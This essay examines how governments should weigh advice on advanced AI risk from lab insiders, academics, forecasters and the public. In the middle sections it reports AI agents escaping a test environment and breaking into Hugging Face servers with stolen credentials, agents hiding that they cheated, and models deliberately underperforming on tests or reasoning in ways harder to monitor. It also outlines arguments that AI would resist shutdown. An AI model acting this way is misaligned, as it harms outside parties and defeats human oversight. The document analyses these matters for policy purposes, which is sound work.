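# Whose expertise should count when governments seek advice on advanced AI risk

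## What governments ask of experts, and how a non-expert can judge them

Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones developers expect to build next. Governments are deciding whether to license these systems, test them before release, hold their makers liable for harm, or leave them unregulated. Few officials who draft these decisions can check the technical claims behind them, so most depend on advisers, who disagree with one another.

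Four groups have some claim to be heard. Researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, build the systems and see them first. Independent academics and critics study the systems or their effects on society. Superforecasters are people selected by the organisers of forecasting tournaments for their unusually accurate predictions, regardless of their subject knowledge. Members of the public would live with the consequences of a bad decision, whether or not they know how a model works.

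### Four questions that arrive together

A minister who asks whether a new model is safe to release is asking four questions: what the system can do now, what its successors will do, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much risk is acceptable.

What AI systems can do now can be measured, but the measurements conflict. One worry is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, because written tests of biological knowledge miss the hand skills that bench work requires. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reported that novices with AI were about four times as accurate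 on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score for comparison. Both results can be right because the studies tested different skills. The laboratory result also concerns models that are now more than a year old. The right adviser on this question knows how experiments fail at the bench and how to run a trial.

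A specialist in biology or biosecurity may be a poor guide to what the next AI systems will do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed such specialists, along with superforecasters, about when AI would reach certain capabilities that raise the risk of an epidemic. The respondents did not expect these capabilities until 2030, but some arrived within months. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Expertise in virology had not enabled the specialists to predict how fast machine learning would advance.

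For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, and an expert could have had any of these very different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. In the biology survey, reported more fully in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached capabilities such as matching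 top virologists on that troubleshooting test. An official who hears "10%" from one adviser and "1.5%" from another has not necessarily heard a disagreement, because the events, time spans and conditions all differ.

Then somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In most safety engineering, this means stating a tolerable combination of likelihood and severity, and justifying it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly set a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards and use it as a proxy for risk. Whoever sets that level is deciding how much risk other people must accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a zero for how it set its risk tolerance, and found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators about it.

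Technical knowledge does not settle questions of value. Holst (2023) points out in *Worries About Philosopher Experts* that governments choose advisers for their technical skill and then let them advise on values, where they may have no extra competence. Even if some people do reason better than others about values, a non-expert will struggle to identify them. Advisers also cannot keep values wholly out of factual questions, because how much evidence to demand before calling a model dangerous depends on how bad it would be to wrongly call it dangerous or wrongly call it safe. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

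### Who counts as an expert

Governments usually have to decide which experts to invite before the experts have agreed among themselves, because politics moves faster than scientific consensus. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans 2002) starts from this problem and distinguishes two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can discuss that work competently with those who do it but cannot do it themselves. Collins and Evans drew the distinction from their own field, sociology, where a researcher who spends years among physicists learns to discuss physics well but still cannot build a detector. In AI, an engineer who trains frontier models has contributory expertise in training them. A good civil servant or journalist who works on AI may have interactional expertise.

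Certificates are a bad guide to both contributory and interactional expertise. Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved on the fells. By Collins and Evans's standard they had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the government's scientists, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. Only one side needs interactional expertise to combine two bodies of knowledge, so the scientists could have learned enough about the farmers' work to discuss it with them, or someone who understood both fields could have represented the farmers. A ministry with a few staff who can discuss technical work competently with AI engineers is in a much better position than one with none.

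Collins and Evans argue that the public will resist technical decisions made by a closed circle of certified experts, and often with good reason, as in Cumbria. They call this the "problem of legitimacy". The usual remedy is to include people without formal qualifications, but that creates the "problem of extension", which is how to decide where to stop. They would draw the line around specialist experience, certified or not. Everyone else keeps a say as a citizen or a stakeholder, for political reasons rather than technical ones. This applies to scientists from other fields too, so a celebrated physicist with no experience of AI counts as a member of the public on the technical questions.

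An official has to decide which fields are relevant before asking who is expert within them. Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing to say about that choice, so their typology helps least where AI policy most needs help. A critic in American Scientist illustrates the objection with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, in which judges had to decide whether epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooling of earlier studies all deserved a hearing. The typology works when a problem clearly belongs to one specialty. Several specialties have a claim to AI risk, including machine learning, security, biology, economics and the young field of AI safety, and much of the dispute is over which of them should lead.

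### Goldman's five tests

An official who cannot judge a subject may have to choose between two experts who disagree about it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks what evidence such a person can reasonably use. He traces the problem back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered how anyone but a doctor could tell a doctor from a pretender. Goldman lists five sources of evidence.

**Arguments.** The official can listen to both experts. Most of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether it is true. But the outsider can notice whether one side keeps answering objections while the other never does. Suppose a sceptic about AI risk says that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and an opponent replies that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent that. The official cannot tell who is right,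 but can see whether the sceptic has an answer. However, the official may mistake quick, polished replies for expertise. Goldman warns about well-coached witnesses, and several sides of the AI debate have people who argue in public for a living.

**Agreement by other experts.** It seems obvious that a view with more experts behind it deserves more trust. Goldman shows that it may deserve no more at all. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. Learning X's view should multiply the official's odds on H by this ratio:

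P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

Learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds again, by a ratio that takes X's view as given:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

As an invented example, suppose X believes true claims of this sort 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The ratio is then 4, and an official who began at even odds moves to 80% confidence. If Y is just as reliable and reached the view separately, the odds go up fourfold again and confidence reaches 94%. If Y simply follows X, Y would have agreed whether H was true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 80%, even with fifty more followers. Y can know X's work and still add evidence, as long as Y examined X's reasons and would sometimes have caught a mistake if there had been one.

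AI experts are often far from independent in this sense. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, including about ten AI safety researchers. The safety researchers rejected the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, scoring it 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But most of them had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. The sceptics' views were also correlated, in that respondents who thought future AI would be a mere tool tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, participants saw one another's answers between rounds and could revise their own.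 This process clears up misunderstandings, and anonymity reduces the influence of famous names, but the 272 participants' final answers are still not independent.

**Credentials.** A degree or a senior post shows that established people in a field judged someone competent. Goldman treats this as another form of agreement, so it has the same weakness. In AI, a credential also may not cover the question being asked, because the label "AI expert" doesn't specify which part of the subject a person knows. All of Field's respondents knew about machine learning algorithms, yet 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety that systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than others about the harder machine learning concepts. These figures don't prove the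 safety researchers right. Astrologers know more astrology than astronomers do, but familiarity with a theory counts as expertise only if the theory is sound.

**Interests and biases.** If one of two rival experts has a reason to distort the truth and the other has none, it makes sense to trust the second. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests are also relatively easy for an outsider to discover. Frontier lab employees, for example, have salaries, and often shares, that depend on their lab's success. But the test helps only when one side has no such interest, which is rare in disputes about AI risk. A safety researcher whose grants depend on the danger being real has a stake, and so does a critic known for scorning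 the danger, who has a reputation to protect. Goldman thinks the worst case is a bias shared by a whole field, because the colleagues who might have exposed it have it too.

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Almost nobody can work out today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether it happens. An expert whose predictions keep coming true must know something, and an outsider can confirm them without learning astronomy.

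The laboratory trial with novices offered a test of this kind for AI advisers. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions collected before the trial's results came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to succeed at three core tasks. The true figures were 7% and 5%. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is real evidence, of a kind that most subjects of political argument lack. But while most forecasters expected too much in this trial, forecasters, including superforecasters, were too slow in the survey where they expected certain capabilities only by 2030. A good score on one sort of question does not obviously carry over to another, even within biology. There is no such record for predictions of catastrophe,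 and if one ever begins, it will come too late to use.

All five tests also require a little more knowledge than they seem to. An official needs some knowledge of a field to tell a real rebuttal from an evasion, or to know who trained with whom. The tests work best in combination, and when used by someone who has at least begun to pick up interactional expertise.

### Why governments use some advice and ignore the rest

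Even when an official chooses a sound adviser, the advice may have no effect. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied why this happens in water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice influences decisions when its users see it as salient (relevant to the choice they face, at the time they have to make it), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced fairly, with due regard to the people affected). A serious lack of one is not offset by strength in the other two. The governments that had signed the UN's biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had answered questions the governments were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which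 reviews climate research for governments, participants from developing countries complained that the panel had too few scientists from their regions.

An adviser cannot simply maximise all three, because raising one can lower another. If scientists let decision-makers help set the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. If scientists work in isolation to protect their credibility, they may answer the wrong questions, and the people they excluded may call the process unfair. The trade-off is sometimes milder. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose what they wanted to know about a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Scientists built the model and put it through peer review, and two local officials whom both sides trusted carried messages between them. In parts of Texas without such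 go-betweens, local managers who were ready to restrict pumping lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

These are case studies, and Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for the balance. Their three qualities also describe how people perceive advice. A panel could look relevant, sound and fair to everyone and still be wrong, so Goldman's tests remain necessary. The same tension arises in AI. Staff from frontier labs could tell an advisory panel things about unreleased systems that nobody else knows, but their presence could persuade everyone else that the companies had written the report. The UN and the EU both had to take a position on this when they set up their AI panels.

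The role an adviser takes also matters. The political scientist Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four. The pure scientist stays out of policy, and the science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, usually to one preferred option, while the "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out the range of options and the consequences of each. Given the same evidence about AI, an advocate might tell a minister to license the largest models, while a broker would present licensing, compulsory testing, liability for harm and waiting, with the likely drawbacks of each.

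Pielke thinks a democracy needs open advocacy, but he objects to stealth advocates, who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A common example in AI is an adviser who is asked how likely a disaster is and replies that the risk is "unacceptable" or "negligible", without admitting that this is a judgement about how much risk to accept. In a later essay under the same title, Pielke argues that one person can rarely act as arbiter or broker on a heated subject, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He would give both jobs to committees with recognised authority and good connections to policymakers, though he adds that even the most authoritative committees sometimes slip into advocacy.

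## The case for the people who build the systems

Any committee that advises on AI needs to know what the newest systems can do, and before release usually only the company that trained a system knows. This is the main reason to give frontier-lab researchers a lot of weight. They use the unreleased models, know what went into the training, and are the first to find out when something goes wrong. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that regulators of older industries could mostly count on stable technologies and open processes. AI companies change their technology quickly and take many of the decisive steps in private, so a regulator without inside knowledge may not even know what to ask.

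### What outsiders would have missed

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Hugging Face might have noticed the intrusion by itself, but it couldn't have told what test the agents came from or what instructions they had. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed report on the incident in late August, but even this independent evidence depended on OpenAI's consent, because OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate.

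Another case concerns "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and they call a model "monitorable" if this works. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired published a letter about the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models and that Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had worked on finding the cause. Outsiders can test a finished model, but finding out which change in training made its reasoning harder to monitor requires comparing versions that never leave the lab.

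Outsiders have an even harder time seeing whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the evidence consists of a company's own work records. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on this question.

The same cases show the weakness of relying on insiders. Officials who learn about a system only from its maker know only what the maker chooses to tell them. Von Knebel calls this danger "information capture". A company can overwhelm a regulator with technical material or share only material that favours its case, and a regulator with no other source can't detect either.

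### What papers leave out

Even full disclosure would not make outsiders equal to insiders, because insiders also have what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into writing. In the early 1970s Harry Collins, one of the two sociologists behind the typology of expertise described earlier, studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even these people could not always say which details of their own device mattered.

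Someone who has trained large models has a sense of which tricks that work on a small model will fail on a big one, and of whether a bad test result comes from a weak model or a badly run test. This last skill matters to governments because a dangerous-capability test is of little use unless the testers can get the model to do its best, which developers call "elicitation". A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Google's October report has separate sections on elicitation and deliberate underperformance. A ministry that reads only the final scores has to trust that someone competent dealt with both problems.

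Google also provides an example of well-informed outsiders misjudging a lab. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini, Google's family of models, was finished and that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. By November Google was back at the top of the industry's rankings. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, said the lab had placed the decisive bets six or seven months before, according to *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* interview. If so, people inside the lab had good reason to expect the recovery while outsiders were writing the lab off. However, Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the recovery, and people tend to remember the bets that succeeded.

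### Executives, researchers and people who have left

"The labs" don't have one opinion, and a government that asks a lab for advice should care who turns up.

Executives know about work across the whole company and can make promises on its behalf. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. No researcher could have made that commitment. But what executives say about AI also reaches investors. Morris reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after investors baulked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI this year.

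Capability researchers, who make the models more powerful, are the best source on what the next model will probably do. They are the plainest example of contributory expertise, but that expertise is narrow. A person can be superb at training models and have thought very little about how someone might misuse them or why a model might resist correction. Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, three of the best known, all left Google after its reorganisation this summer, so governments can sometimes get this knowledge without going through a company's press office.

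Safety researchers look for failures. Korbak and colleagues write that they "see risks before anyone else", and this is almost literally true of failures that appear in internal testing. But most people who choose this work believed in the danger before they started. They also move between a small number of organisations. Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. By Goldman's reasoning, when an OpenAI safety researcher and an outside evaluator agree, an official should check whether they used to work together before treating their opinions as independent.

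Former staff no longer need an employer's permission to speak, though they are usually still bound by confidentiality, and some have a grievance. Their technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Korbak can describe OpenAI's models as they were in September 2026, but that description will be out of date by next autumn. A former employee's knowledge of how the company makes decisions, such as who can delay a release and what happens to someone who tries, stays current for longer.

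### Two accounts of progress at Google DeepMind

Governments want to know whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, because a fast feedback loop would leave them little time to react. Google DeepMind gave two answers to that question within two months.

In October Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It added that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

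In the interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this covers helping scientists to design, train and debug new models.

These statements can both be true. Let p be the share of the development cycle that AI can help with, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole cycle then speeds up by

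1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

As a hypothetical example, if writing code takes a fifth of the time between models and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole cycle goes only about 1.2 times as fast, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before. An engineer would call the faster coding a major factor, while a risk assessor looking for a runaway loop could fairly say there was no significant acceleration. More models had also come out between the two statements, and faster releases don't necessarily mean faster growth in capability.

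Still, each answer suited its occasion. Acceleration is bad news in a safety report, since it brings forward the point at which a lab might lose control, but it is a selling point in an interview just after a product launch, when investors are worried about spending. Kavukcuoglu did add that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. To choose between these accounts, an official needs to know how long the lab takes to get from an idea to a tested result, with and without AI help, and how this has changed over the year. Judging which insider is more honest won't settle it. Only Google has these figures, which is a reason to consult its researchers and to ask for more than they volunteer.

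### How lab leaders' predictions have fared

If inside knowledge gives lab leaders foresight, their public predictions should show it. Here are five with dates, from Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: in two or three years a model could pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation | Hit, and if anything too cautious: by 2025 a model matched top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting |
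| Amodei, July 2023: in two to three years AI could supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack | Unclear: AI helped novices greatly with biology problems on a computer, but mid-2025 models made no significant difference at the bench |
| Musk, March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Miss |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce | Half right: programmers took up coding agents in 2025, but most companies' output did not visibly change |
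| Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Miss for the software industry as a whole; in October 2025 Amodei said it was true within Anthropic |

Five predictions are far too few for a score, and someone else might pick a different five. But these suggest that the leaders are better at predicting what a model will be able to do than how soon the rest of the world will change because of it. The clearest case is Amodei's forecast about code, which was nearly right for Anthropic and well off for everybody else. People at a frontier lab see early how their own workplace will change, and can easily make the mistake of assuming the whole economy will change the same way.

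The predictions that missed were also all too early. Early dates suit companies that need to raise money, so officials should be a bit warier of them. In forecasts of capability, though, being too early has often been the smaller mistake. The biosecurity specialists and superforecasters described above were years too late. A bigger problem is that lab leaders seldom attach a probability to a clearly defined event. They use words like "may", "could" and "probably", which are almost impossible to score, and until that changes, the evidence about their record will remain anecdotal.

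### What insiders are free to say

Inside knowledge helps a government only if the people who have it can talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused would lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and the company released former employees from the promise.

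The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worries AI researchers is still legal because nobody has regulated it. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

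Legislators have since closed some of this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even where the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. But the Californian law protects only reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities. It doesn't cover conversations with journalists or outside evaluators, which were the subject of the dispute at OpenAI.

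OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe any of them, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

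The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says a manager told him in person, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also deny leaking to the press, and fear that OpenAI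 will use their dismissal as a reason to cut back outside auditors' access. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, as NPR reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Both sides agree that Wang opened the email and that Korbak talked to METR a great deal. They disagree about whether this broke the rules, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was going on. The three may have broken a policy, and OpenAI may also have been willing to forgive the same lapse in someone less troublesome. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell until it publishes its evidence.

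Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. If so, those people's silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab is hiding a serious problem, and that staff never raise false alarms. If staff feel free to talk, and there is an 80% chance that somebody would reveal such a problem, hearing nothing lowers the official's estimate to about 2%. If staff are frightened and the chance of somebody talking is only 20%, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 8%. A government that gives insiders stronger protection can therefore learn more from their silence.

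### Builders as advisers in Washington

The United States has recently gone further than most governments in putting technology companies at the centre of its advice. On 25 March 2026 the White House named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside volunteers. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all are current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist who shared a Nobel prize for work on quantum phenomena. The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and the venture capitalist David Sacks.

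Earlier councils also had many members from industry, but most were heads of research and chief technology officers. By Taylor's count, eight of the 15 people on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists, and only two were chief executives. So the strongest argument for insiders, that they have worked on the systems and know what the papers leave out, applies only weakly to the new group. It probably applies best to Sergey Brin, who came out of retirement to lead Google's AI work. None of the 13 members was appointed as a safety researcher.

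There is a reasonable defence of the council's membership. Kenny Evans, a science-policy specialist at Rice University, says it has historically reflected the president's priorities, and AI and quantum technology are this president's top priorities. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* notes that subcommittees do most of the council's work and that staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports, so the members don't have to supply all the expertise themselves. People who have paid for data centres and chip factories know things about cost and delay that a professor may not. The president can also appoint up to 11 more members.

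This defence works better for some questions than for others. Sacks said the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI, and executives are well placed to advise on that. They are a poor choice for judging how much risk the public should bear from their own products, even without the evidence that financial ties bias advice. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that the council did not include a single biologist. It would have to look elsewhere for nearly all its knowledge about whether AI helps people make pathogens.

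A more general objection would apply even if every member were an excellent engineer who owned no shares. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, argues that American officials habitually treat AI policy as a technical subject and hand it to technologists. Mittelsteadt, who is a computer scientist, thinks this is understandable. Government has often lacked technical skill, and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov in 2013 showed the harm this can do. But someone who knows how a model works does not necessarily know how it will affect wages, copyright or schools.

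Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. The law required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Yet the project arose from a worry that the high cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI, which is a question for economists. The task force produced a 104-page report with detailed plans for running the resource and two paragraphs on whether the problem existed. Mittelsteadt believes that in most cases it didn't. That is debatable, particularly for the largest models, but his criticism holds either way, because the engineers designed the resource before anyone had checked that it was needed.

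Donald Trump took almost the opposite approach in October when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists its leading members as Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four is an AI researcher, but they have authority over agencies that can act, which no advisory council has. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

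Of those groups, the AI companies know by far the most about the technology, so the task force will need its own technical staff to check what the companies tell it. Von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to hire such people because private companies pay more. Kupor's office sets the rules for federal hiring, so his seat on the task force may be more important than it looks.

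## The case for independent academics and critics

Governments can check what AI companies tell them by hiring their own technical staff or by asking academics, who don't need a company's permission to speak. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru objected and lost her job, though Google says she resigned. But Google had no authority over her co-author Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out a few months later.

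Academics are expected to show their work, so anyone can look for mistakes in a published survey or experiment. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the evidence behind October's firings. Publishing makes academics' errors easier to find, though it doesn't make them unbiased, and some take industry money.

Universities also employ many people from fields that have few specialists at frontier labs. Lawyers can explain who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a server, and economists can judge whether a shortage of computing power is worth solving. Safety engineers have studied for decades how complex systems fail. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, AI developers have made limited use of that knowledge, although researchers have begun to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Even some insiders want more outside help. Forlini (2026) reports in *After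 months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* that an OpenAI safety researcher described a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

An official who invites "an academic" could get any of at least three quite different opinions about advanced AI.

### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. His research helped create the neural networks behind today's models. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Both think humanity could lose control of AI.

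*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual argument for AI existential risk. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Russell's example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Because of instrumental convergence, a capable system would have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources whatever its goal. The system might therefore resist if people noticed its goal was wrong and tried to correct it. If AI had by then improved itself far beyond human ability, people might be unable to stop it.

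In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described incidents from this year in which AI agents escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide that they had cheated. For years before that, sceptics could reply that nobody had seen a system behave like this. Bengio asked for licences, compulsory incident reports and liability insurance. Developers would also have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to release. His concerns extend beyond rogue machines, since he listed misuse and concentrated power as global threats alongside loss of control. Russell said in June that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news item *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

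The incidents support some steps of the argument much better than others. They show agents breaking rules and evading oversight to get a better result on a task, but they do not show an agent that people were unable to stop.

This autumn brought new evidence for the step about self-improvement. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, each solving a well-known open problem. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, notes that they include problems in percolation theory that he had worked on without success in the 1990s. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for decades the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who thinks the same methods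 should make AI very good at anything with a definite test. Part of the work of improving AI has such tests.

Bengio doesn't work for a frontier lab, which counts in his favour on Goldman's test of interests. But he has interests of his own. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build trustworthy AI, has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

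### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offers an alternative to both utopian and catastrophic forecasts. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that its effects will arrive gradually because organisations take years to rearrange their work around an invention. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

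They also think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Field cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no past extinctions by AI to count, as an insurer would count similar events, and no theory of AI comparable to the well-tested physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which nobody can check for an event like this. They argue that a state needs better grounds before it restricts what people may do.

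One objection is that a government can't avoid guessing how large the risk is. If it declines to license frontier models because the risk is too uncertain, it is acting as though the risk were fairly low. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is to choose policies that are worth having across a wide range of probabilities, such as stronger cyber defences. This works well for cheap measures but helps little with an expensive one, such as a pause in training, which makes sense only if the danger is large.

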